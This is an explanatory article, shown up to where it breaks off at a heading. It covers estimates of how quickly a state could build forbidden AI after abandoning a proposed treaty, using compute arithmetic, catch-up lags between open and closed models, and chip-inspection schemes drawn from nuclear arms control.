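# Published estimates of AI breakout time under proposed treaty regimes

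## What a breakout-time estimate measures

Breakout time is the time from a state's decision to break or leave an agreement until it reaches a stated capability, usually one that the agreement forbids. The term comes from nuclear arms control. Since 2023, researchers have also applied it to proposed AI treaties, which would forbid systems above a certain level of ability.

Supporters of such treaties want governments to halt or slow the development of the most capable AI. They mainly fear that someone will build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. No treaty of this kind is in force. Most proposals rely on controlling the specialised chips used to train AI models. Training means running one very long calculation over text and other data on thousands of these chips. Few companies can make them,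 and inspectors can count them. Knowledge is harder to control, because a state that signs keeps its engineers and what they know about training. It may also keep some chips that inspectors never found. Breakout time measures how much protection a treaty gives against a signatory that later decides to abandon it.

Published estimates range from a few months to more than a decade. Analysts disagree partly about facts, such as how many chips a country could hide. But they also use "breakout time" to mean different things, so two estimates can differ widely without contradicting each other.

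In nuclear policy, the term refers more narrowly to the time a country needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The usual benchmark is 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Iran was two to three months from that amount before an interim deal in 2013. The full 2015 deal capped its centrifuges and uranium stockpile, which lengthened the time to about twelve months for the first decade. Brookings (2015) called breakout time one of the most important criteria for the deal. Advocates of an AI pause have since proposed their own breakout margins, in one case two to three years.

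### The choices behind an estimate

Nuclear analysts use the same endpoint, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, so each analyst has to pick a target capability, the level of AI that counts as breakout. One common choice is the frontier, meaning the most capable systems that exist at a given date or are permitted by an agreement. Another is superintelligence. A state aiming for today's frontier knows that such systems are possible and roughly what they cost, because somebody has already built them. Nobody has published a method for building superintelligence, so an estimate for that target has to include the time needed to find one.

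The starting capability matters just as much. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort of reaching weapons grade, so a modest stock of 20 percent material greatly shortened Iran's breakout time. A treaty that lets everyone keep models just below the forbidden level would shorten breakout time in the same way. Unlike enriched uranium, a capable model also speeds up the remaining work, because it helps researchers write code and run experiments.

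The number of chips available to a state depends on what the treaty allows, how well inspectors enforce it, and how many chips the state has hidden from them. Counting only large data centres would underestimate this number. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a state could link many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each and train one large model across all of them. They expect a state breaking a treaty to prefer this approach because it is easier to conceal. For the same reason, they recommend that inspectors track chips from the factory onward rather than rely on finding secret buildings.

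Chips also become more useful as researchers find better ways to train AI. An analyst therefore has to assume how fast algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of computation produces, will rise after the treaty begins. That rate could be close to today's if research continues openly, or much lower if the treaty bans such research and the ban holds. It is one of the hardest inputs to estimate. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verifying any agreement, because the same limit on computation allows more capability as methods improve.

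Finally, a state can break out covertly or withdraw from the agreement openly. In a covert breakout, it still claims to comply, so it can use only its hidden chips and must also conceal the electricity, buildings and staff. After an open withdrawal, it uses every chip on its territory. Nuclear analysts make a similar distinction. In *Background and Status of Iran's Nuclear Program*, the Arms Control Association describes a crash programme in which Iran would either eject inspectors and use its declared facilities, or try to finish at undeclared ones before anyone noticed.

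### Detection, response and intent

Breakout time is easy to confuse with detection time and response time. Detection time is how long the other parties take to notice that a breakout has begun. Response time is how long they then take to agree on countermeasures and make them work.

A treaty gives protection only if breakout time is longer than detection time and response time combined. If breakout takes twelve months and the other parties notice after nine, they have three months left to act, so a headline figure of "one year" would mislead. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, and its test includes whether inspectors can detect a violation early enough for the warning to matter. Open withdrawal reduces detection time to roughly zero, but it also gives the departing state far more chips.

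Breakout time also measures capacity rather than intent. Iran began to exceed the limits of the 2015 deal in May 2019, after the United States had withdrawn. By June 2020, estimates of its breakout time had fallen from about twelve months to between three and six. Yet the US State Department judged that same month that Iran was not engaged in key activities needed to design and build a weapon. The Arms Control Association concludes that governments still had time to influence Iran's decision. It adds that analysts often base breakout estimates on worst-case assumptions, which is reasonable for planning but makes the estimates poor predictions. Likewise, an AI breakout time of six months means that a state could reach the target in six months if it tried hard and things went well.

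### Timing one training run

The simplest estimates treat breakout as a single training run and ask how long the run would take. Four quantities go into the calculation.

Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. They count chips in H100-equivalents (H100e) so that they can add up chips of different makes and ages. One H100e is the computing power of one H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format developers commonly use for training. Real runs fall well short of this peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large, well-managed cluster.

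The basic formula is then:

breakout time = preparation time + required FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Preparation time covers everything before the run starts: moving the chips, connecting them, securing power, and assembling data and code.

A state with 10,000 H100e would need about 290 days to carry out a training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Together the chips would perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so the run would take 25 million seconds. If algorithmic efficiency doubled, the state could reach the same capability with half the computation, in about 145 days. A 2023 US executive order, now revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and leading developers have since exceeded that size.

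The table gives the length of the same run, without preparation time, for other numbers of chips.

| Chips (H100e) | 40% utilisation | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation, efficiency doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 15.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 580 days | 145 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 58 days | 14 days |

The table includes a 20% column because a covert project may well have poor utilisation. Chips at scattered sites have to exchange data over slower links, and engineers working in secret cannot easily get help from the manufacturer when something fails.

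Extra chips do not shorten preparation time, so breakout time cannot fall below it. With 90 days of preparation, the state with 10,000 chips needs a total of about 380 days, and a state with 100,000 chips needs about 120. Ten times as many chips therefore cuts the total by a factor of only about three. For a state with very many chips, the estimate depends almost entirely on how quickly it could organise itself, and there is little data on that.

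When chips are scarce, a state may finish sooner by waiting for training methods to improve. A state with 1,000 chips that began at once would train for 7.9 years. If efficiency doubles every year, its best plan is to wait about two and a half years, by which time the required computation has fallen more than fivefold, and then train for a little under a year and a half. The total is 3.9 years, about half of what the simple formula gives. (In general, if efficiency doubles every *d* years, waiting shortens the total whenever the run would otherwise last longer than *d* ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 *d*.) If efficiency doubled only every three years, the total would be about seven years. So for small hidden stocks, the assumed rate of progress can matter as much as the chip count, and a treaty that slows research on methods lengthens breakout time even if no more chips are found.

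An analyst can also run the formula backwards to find how many chips could go undetected without breakout time falling below a chosen minimum. For a run of 10^26 FLOP to take at least a year at 40% utilisation, a state must have no more than about 7,900 H100e outside the inspectors' view. If efficiency doubles, that limit falls to about 4,000, and a treaty that still allows 7,900 provides a margin of six months instead of a year.

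Inspectors can apply the same arithmetic to chips they already know about. The example run uses about 69 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running around the clock for 290 days. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. The operator then has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult in practice. Inspectors would want to re-run some of the declared work on machines that both sides trust, and such machines do not yet exist.

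### Timing a research programme

The formula estimates how long one training run takes, assuming that the state already knows what to run and that the run works on the first attempt. It leaves out the smaller experiments developers use to choose a design, the large runs that fail, and the further training that makes a raw model useful. If the target is a new capability, it also leaves out the research needed to discover how to achieve it.

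Nuclear estimates have the same gap. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* cautions that the milestone in the Iranian case is enough uranium gas for one bomb, and that building the bomb comes afterwards. According to press leaks, Israel's defence minister received an assessment in June 2020 that Iran was six months from having the material and about two years from a finished weapon.

How much the omission matters for AI depends on what the state is trying to build. If it wants to copy today's frontier models and has a good account of how others built them, the time for one run plus preparation is a fair approximation, though it may be slightly too short. For superintelligence, there is no reliable figure for the formula's numerator, the compute required. Guesses of 10^28 and 10^30 FLOP give answers that differ by a factor of a hundred.

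Some researchers therefore simulate the progress of research itself. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario, lists a series of milestones. One is an AI that can do the job of the best human AI researcher, only faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. A higher one is an AI vastly better than any human researcher, and the highest is superintelligence. For each gap between milestones, the forecast estimates how long the work would take if only humans did it, and how much the AI systems available at that stage would speed it up. To use hypothetical figures, if a gap would take human researchers ten years and AI makes research twenty times faster, the gap takes six months. Both inputs are judgments, and nobody has yet observed the higher milestones. But the method represents the process that matters for superintelligence, which the formula for a single run cannot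 do.

A shortage of chips also affects research differently from a single run. In the formula, a tenfold cut in computing power makes the run ten times longer. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's best guess that the same cut makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval from 3.5 to 8. The AI Futures Project is a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, and an intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI research, which in turn produces better AI systems. One plausible reason for the difference is that research has diminishing returns to hardware. A team with ten times the chips runs many more experiments but learns less from the later ones.

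The difference between the two rules grows as chips get scarcer. If a second tenfold cut in computing power also slowed research sixfold, a project with one hundredth of the computing power would do its research 36 times more slowly, while a single run would be 100 times slower. The ends of Larsen's interval give about 12 and 64 instead of 36. This extrapolation is speculative, and a secret project would be short of people as well as chips, which should slow it further. Larsen attributes most of the uncertainty to disagreement about how fast software is improving now, so the assumed rate of progress matters as much in the simulations as in the simpler arithmetic.

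### The three regimes

Breakout time also depends on the rules that a state is breaking, and the published estimates fall under three kinds of regime.

When there is no agreement to break, the nearest equivalent of breakout time is the time a follower needs to reach the frontier, limited only by its own resources. This is the baseline for the other regimes, since a treaty adds protection only to the extent that it makes this time longer.

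Under caps, the parties limit how many chips each may hold, how many it may add each year, or how much computation may go into one training run. Chips mostly stay with their owners. Scher and Thiergart use the size of a run as a stand-in for danger because the field does not yet understand safety well enough to write a treaty about danger directly. A weaker agreement would let states train whatever they like but require them to declare large runs in advance. Daley argues that such warning would still be useful to two rivals who both expect to keep developing AI. Because this agreement would not limit capability, a breakout-time estimate could measure only how long a state could keep an undeclared run secret.

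Under a regime of monitored facilities, the parties gather their chips into declared data centres where the others can check both the hardware and the work it is doing. The fullest version is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two governments first trace almost all existing chips, then move them to licensed sites that the other side's auditors may inspect. A state that wants to cheat must use chips that never reached a licensed site, so an estimate of covert breakout time starts with the size of that hidden stock.

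## How quickly followers reach the frontier when there is no agreement

Without an agreement, a country or company behind the frontier usually matches the best public models within three to ten months. A treaty under which a signatory could still reach the frontier in eight months would therefore add little protection beyond this usual lag.

A follower's distance from the frontier can be described by its raw lead or its catch-up time. The raw lead is the number of months since the leader first had the follower's current capability, and analysts can estimate it from test scores. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped advancing. Nobody has observed catch-up time, because no leader has stopped.

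### Measured lags

Most measurements compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models that companies sell only as a service. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of how far China is behind the United States.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a general capability index and finding the first day on which a public closed model scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

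The measured lag depends on the date used, because the lag grows daily until the follower's next release. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. However, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, when the lag was 52 days.

Other comparisons mostly give longer lags. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists the comparisons the group has made since 2025, both on its own general index and on narrower skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the group's result for cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, leads the open-weight models. Epoch AI also compares Chinese models with American ones directly. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and separates those with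 public questions from those with private ones.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It used 70 short tasks, plus simulated networks that a model had to attack without help. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the long attacks, although AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

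| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best Chinese open-weight model vs closed models, general index | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best US open-weight model vs closed models, general index | 6 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight vs closed models, general index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight vs closed models, general index | 4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight vs closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 |
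| Barry, October 2026 | Open-weight vs closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight vs closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 (6–10 through most of 2025) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight vs closed models, public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight vs closed models, private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese vs US models, general index | 7 on average (range 4–14) |

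The last row is the most relevant to a treaty between states. The lag of open-weight models partly reflects which companies choose to publish their weights. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is six months behind the frontier even though the United States leads it.

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that the shorter lag estimates overstate how quickly followers catch up. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and followers may do this more than leaders. If so, private benchmarks give the better estimate, and the true lag is closer to eight months than to three.

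### The distance to unreleased models

All these comparisons measure the time between public releases. A company may test a new model or use it internally for months before releasing it, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Followers also have unreleased models, so the error in the measured lag is the difference between the leader's delay and the follower's. If the leader holds each model back for four months and the follower for one, a public lag of four months corresponds to a real lag of seven.

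A treaty freeze would also have to cover internal models, so a state trying to match the best frozen system would have further to go than public scores suggest.

A measured lag also covers only the progress a follower has already matched, and later progress may be harder to match. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched models from before those jumps. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

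### Why copying is faster than discovery

A follower is aiming for a target that someone has already reached, so it can skip many of the experiments that failed. It can read what the leaders publish, hire people who worked for them, or steal their secrets. It can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers to large numbers of questions.

These advantages partly make up for a shortage of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Yet Z.ai's GLM models were only four to seven months behind in the cybersecurity tests.

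Individual training runs show a similar saving. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the general index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, about one eleventh as much. It labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Some of the saving also comes from general progress in training methods, which benefits leaders too.

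The size of the leader's original training run is a poor guide to how much compute a follower needs. A state with 10,000 H100e at 40% utilisation would take about 190 days to repeat a run the size of GPT-5's, but 17 days to repeat one the size of Kimi K2.5's. An analyst who uses the GPT-5 figure in the single-run formula could overestimate breakout time by a factor of ten, at least when the target is a capability that someone else already has.

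### If the leader halts

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, and estimates that China would take approximately a year to catch up if the United States halted. The post proposes rules for slowing American AI companies and argues that the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close. It concludes that the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

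China would take longer to catch up than the length of the American lead because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies would have less and less to learn from them as the gap closed. If the lead is six months and catching up takes twelve, China would cover the remaining distance at half the speed the United States did. With the same catch-up time, China would move at a third of the American speed if the lead is four months, and at two thirds if it is eight.

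The four-to-eight-month lead fits Epoch AI's average of seven months. The one-year figure has much less support, since the AI Futures Project gives reasons for it but no calculation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses these numbers to model a pause and derives a formula for catch-up time, but describes the numbers as judgments used for illustration.

Followers could catch up in far less than the estimated year by stealing the best model's parameters, which would give them its capability as soon as they could run it. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are nowhere near secure against a major state's intelligence services. Better security would slow followers down, and the AI Futures Project thinks that slowing AI development while rapidly improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead at superhuman levels of ability.

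Still, a year is the best available baseline for a treaty that freezes the frontier but does nothing about chips. China could reach the frozen frontier in about that time if it used all its computing power openly.

The baseline applies only to the follower. The United States is already at the frontier, so its breakout time to that point is zero. For an American breakout, the target has to be something nobody has built yet.

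### The date of superintelligence without a deal

For superintelligence, the baseline is when someone would build it in an unrestricted race. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that companies would probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. Readers can derive a narrower estimate from its August post in two steps.

The first step is reaching Automated Coder, the group's term for the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Team members' median dates for this range from 2027 to 2030. The second step is the takeoff from there to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The August post uses 1.5 years as an example. Gan reports that the group's published forecasts for this step have medians of 9 to 18 months, with 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

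Adding the two steps gives these dates for AI that outperforms top experts:

| Length of takeoff | Automated Coder at start of 2027 | At start of 2029 | At end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Late 2027 | Late 2029 | Late 2031 |
| 18 months | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 3.6 years | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 15.5 years | 2042 | 2044 | 2046 |

If Automated Coder is reached at the start of 2029, the middle of the team's range, and takeoff lasts 18 months, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 or 2031, provided the final step takes less than about a year. This is a reasonable central case for a world without a deal, but it depends heavily on the length of the takeoff. Halving the takeoff would bring superintelligence only nine months earlier, while a slow takeoff could delay it by more than a decade.

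How much time a treaty gains depends on the timeline assumed without one. If the no-deal date is 2030 or 2031, the AI Futures Project's proposed delay until 2040 would gain nine or ten years. If takeoff would last 15 years anyway, the delay might gain nothing.

During a takeoff, a follower can also fall much further behind in capability while its lag in months stays the same. In Gan's version of the 18-month takeoff, progress speeds up so much that the second half of the distance takes only about three months. A follower that stayed six months behind on the same path would have covered less than a third of the distance when the leader finished.

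### What a state could assemble by pooling its chips

So far the leaders and followers have been companies, each with its own chips, but a government could combine those chips. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, July 2025) estimates what the United States could achieve this way. It considers a project, started by the government, that takes over most private computing power and spends about as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak.

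They estimate the size of the largest possible training run in two ways, starting first from money and then from chips:

1. The Apollo programme cost about 0.8% of US GDP at its peak, equivalent to $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho assume three years of such spending, with 80% going on hardware.
2. An H100 provides about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for each dollar, and they assume that this improves by 30% a year. A run of 100 days at 40% utilisation, in a number format that doubles the chips' speed, then comes to 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.
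3. For the second estimate, they extend the trend in Nvidia's sales and multiply by the US share of the world's AI computing power. Added to the chips already in the country, this gives about 27 million H100e.
4. They calculate that these chips could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 lies between the two results. It is about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 500 times that of the largest run known when they wrote. They put it about two years ahead of the existing trend. The chip count supports this figure better than the higher one, since 27 million H100e at 40% utilisation and doubled speed would perform about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

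Electricity is the main physical constraint Berg and Ho examine. They calculate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. Power plants above 3 gigawatts have historically taken around five years to build. But companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to direct equipment and electricity to the project. They conclude that chips would run short before power did.

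That conclusion depends on a low estimate of power consumption. By their own figure for a server's power draw, 27 million actual H100s would need about 38 gigawatts. They arrive at 7.4 gigawatts by assuming that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year and by including the 40% utilisation in the calculation. If they reduced power in proportion to utilisation, their estimate is too low, because chips in training draw most of their rated power even when they run far below peak speed. At twice the estimated consumption, the planned gas plants would not supply enough power.

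At 40% utilisation, 27 million H100e could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under three hours, so preparation would take up nearly all of the breakout time to an existing capability. Much the same would be true of China, though it would have fewer chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. One seventh of the American total would be nearly 4 million H100e, enough to finish the same run in less than a day.

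However, a state leaving a treaty could not assemble a stock of chips this large at once. The project Berg and Ho describe buys most of its chips over several years, while a state that withdraws starts with those already on its territory. Their estimate for pooling existing chips under one organisation, without new purchases, is a better guide to that case. Pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, which they equate to about one year of normal growth.

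Pooling also does not remove the need for smaller test runs, which engineers have to do one after another before a run hundreds of times larger than any previous one. Berg and Ho suggest that such work partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and more effort to train than the company had expected. They do not estimate how many months this work would add to a national project.

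## Estimates under caps on chips and training runs, 2023 to 2026

A cap can lengthen breakout time by leaving a state with fewer chips or by keeping the best permitted model further from the forbidden one. Few of the proposals published since 2023 calculate the resulting time. The earliest dealt mainly with how soon inspectors would notice a forbidden training run, while the most recent starts with a chosen breakout time and derives the caps from it.

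### Catching a forbidden run by sampling chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how many chips inspectors would have to examine to detect a large training run. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

Under this scheme, every chip saves a fingerprint of its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. During training, the memory holds part of the model, so the fingerprint links the chip to a particular run. The data centre keeps a record of each run, and inspectors repeat short stretches of the training to check that the record is genuine. A registry tracks who owns each chip from the factory onward. Inspectors examine chips at random and can detect a forbidden run from a single fingerprint.

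The number of inspections depends on what share of its chips the state has to use:

share = required FLOP ÷ (FLOP per chip per day × length of run in days × chips owned)

inspections per round = [log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − share × *q*)] × (length of round ÷ length of run)

Here *p* is the chance of detection the inspectors want, and *q* is the chance that a chip used in the run has saved at least one fingerprint by the time they inspect it.

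Suppose a state owns 10 million H100s and secretly spends 30 days on a training run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors visit monthly and want a 90% chance of catching it. Shavit assumes chips work at full speed, so the run takes 1.47 million chip-days and the state must use 49,000 chips, or 0.49% of its stock. About 95% of those chips will have saved a fingerprint. A chip drawn at random therefore has a 0.47% chance of exposing the run, and inspectors need to draw 494 chips a month, or about 6,000 a year.

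The table gives Shavit's results for other runs, with the same settings.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips owned | Inspections a year, 10 million chips owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 990 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 3,800 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 49,000 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 | 5 million | Run not possible | 58 |

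As a rule of thumb, the number of inspections needed each year is about 2.4 times the number of forbidden runs that the whole stock could complete in a year. Doubling the stock doubles the number of inspections, and so does halving the size of run that inspectors want to catch. Assuming that the chips run at full speed is cautious, because at 40% utilisation the state in the example would need two and a half times as many chips, and about 2,400 inspections a year would be enough.

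Training slowly on a few chips would do little to help a state avoid detection, because each chip would face more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that making a run up to a hundred times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

### From detection to warning

These figures give the chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. By then the state has its model and, as Shavit notes, could copy the weights unnoticed. A treaty meant to give warning has to catch the run earlier.

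Inspectors can catch a large training run before it finishes by looking for smaller runs. The method reliably detects only runs of at least twice the threshold, because fingerprints saved before a run passes the threshold cannot show that it did so. To catch a run of 10^26 FLOP soon after its halfway point, inspectors would therefore set the threshold at a quarter of that size. With a stock of 10 million H100s, this would take about 31,000 inspections a year.

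The amount of warning depends on how many chips the state uses. With 10,000 H100e at 40% utilisation, the run lasts 290 days. Monthly inspections would probably expose it by day 175, leaving almost four months to respond. With 100,000 H100e, the run lasts 29 days, and monthly inspections could easily miss it until it was over. Weekly inspections would probably catch it by day 22, leaving about a week to respond. Weekly inspections would also require almost twice as many inspections a year, because a chip that has worked on the run for only a week has about a 50% chance of having saved a fingerprint.

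Shavit estimates that catching training runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021. The estimate assumes that there are 10 million chips in the world, more than five times the total in 2022, and that each is three times as fast as an H100.

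That makes 30 million H100e, only slightly more than the 27 million that Berg and Ho later projected for the United States alone by the end of 2027. Ten times the assumed stock would require about 2,300 inspectors. Better algorithms also add to the work, because inspectors have to look for smaller training runs to catch the same capability.

The scheme also has gaps that more inspectors would not close. In 2023 hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, and many lacked the necessary security features. Shavit warns that governments might not be able to find or modify these chips, which would set a minimum size for the runs that inspectors can reliably detect. That minimum could be high. If there were 300,000 old chips, each a third as fast as an H100, a state that collected a tenth of them would have 10,000 H100e, as many as in the 290-day example.

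There was also no proven way to stop a state from forging a training record, and chips could not reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit concludes that some chips would need an exemption until they could make that distinction. A state planning to break out could use the exempt chips first.

### How nuclear inspectors set their timetable

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the IAEA bases its inspection schedule on breakout time. The agency estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted nuclear material into a weapon, then inspects often enough to detect the diversion before the weapon is ready. Inspections are typically one, three or twelve months apart, depending on the material. For the most sensitive material, the agency wants a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion,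 close to the 90% that Shavit uses.

Applied to AI, the same rule would give each state a different inspection timetable. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, inspections every three months might be enough for a state with 10,000 H100e, but even monthly inspections would be too infrequent for a state with 100,000.

The inspection timetable would also need frequent revision. Baker reports that critics call the IAEA's intervals outdated because modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than those in use when the agency set the intervals. AI inspectors would face the same problem each time training methods improved.

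Inspections at declared sites also don't detect hidden ones. Under its original agreements, the IAEA checked only the facilities that states declared, and it missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Part of Iraq's programme operated in buildings next to declared facilities. After that discovery, many states accepted stronger agreements that let inspectors visit almost any location. Baker finds no known major failure under these stronger agreements, but notes that hardly any state has tested them.

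Hidden AI sites would probably be harder for inspectors to detect than hidden enrichment sites. Enrichment scatters distinctive uranium particles that inspectors can collect, and AI training has no obvious equivalent. Even the IAEA relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret nuclear facilities, and it can take a long time to rule them out. For 2021, the agency reported that its evaluations were still open for 60 of the 132 states with the stronger inspection agreements. If the breakout time under an AI treaty were one year, a similar delay could use up the whole year.

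Baker is still cautiously optimistic, provided governments prepare. They would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an early inspection system, even an incomplete one, that they could expand quickly.

### Whether an agreement could come in time

Later in 2023, a researcher with an AI safety group in Bristol estimated at least a 40% chance that governments could put such a system in place soon enough to be useful. The forecast concerned an agreement between the United States and China that would ban risky training runs and verify the ban with records kept on chips and visits to data centres.

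The forecast assumes that officials must first become seriously alarmed about AI. It gives a 44% chance that this was already happening in the United States and a 60% chance that it would happen by 2026. Negotiations would then take about four years, a figure taken from another researcher whose 90% confidence interval was two to eight years. The treaty would take perhaps another six months to enter into force, and setting up working inspections would take six to twelve months more. If officials became alarmed in 2026, inspections would begin in about 2031.

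The optimism depends on when advanced AI arrives. The forecast drew on a review of predictions that gave a median date of 2045 for AI that would raise world economic growth above 20% a year. It also suggested that an agreement might lose its value about two years before then, once economies depended too heavily on AI to restrain it. The same timetable would be too slow if superintelligence arrived in 2030 or 2031, the central case derived from the AI Futures Project's figures.

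Governments also might not use the time, even if they had enough. The researcher who supplied the four-year figure put the chance of serious negotiations at only 40%, even if officials and the public in both countries were alarmed and campaigners pushed hard.

### When a compute limit stops working

A cap on the size of training runs can fail even if everyone obeys it. It works only while the forbidden capability takes more computation than the cap allows, and that amount falls as methods improve. The time until the cap fails is:

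years = log(computation needed today ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of algorithmic efficiency)

| Computation needed today, as a multiple of the cap | Efficiency rises 30% a year | Efficiency doubles each year | Efficiency triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 years | 3.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 100 | 17.6 years | 6.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 10,000 | 35.1 years | 13.3 years | 8.4 years |

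Once training is efficient enough to reach a capability within the compute cap, a state can do so without breaking the agreement. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. With efficiency doubling each year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would last 6.6 years if superintelligence would take 10^28 FLOP today, and twice as long if it would take 10^30.

The result also depends on which computation the cap counts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only pre-training, the large run that produces a raw model, because its effect on performance follows well-studied patterns. It acknowledges that later improvements such as fine-tuning can make a model significantly more capable. If these improvements were worth a fivefold increase in pre-training, a hundredfold margin would shrink to twentyfold. With efficiency doubling each year, the cap would fail after 4.3 years instead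 of 6.6.

The 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists the effects of post-training, and of the computation a model uses while answering, among the main uncertainties. It also notes that experts have not yet agreed on exactly how to count FLOP.

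Shavit describes one way a developer could exploit loose counting rules, which is to report a long run as several short ones, each starting from the model that the last one produced. The proposed remedy is to require every run to start from random numbers that inspectors can check. That would prevent the trick but also rule out the ordinary practice of building on an existing model, unless the rules added together the computation from both stages of training.

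### Limits meant to last twenty years

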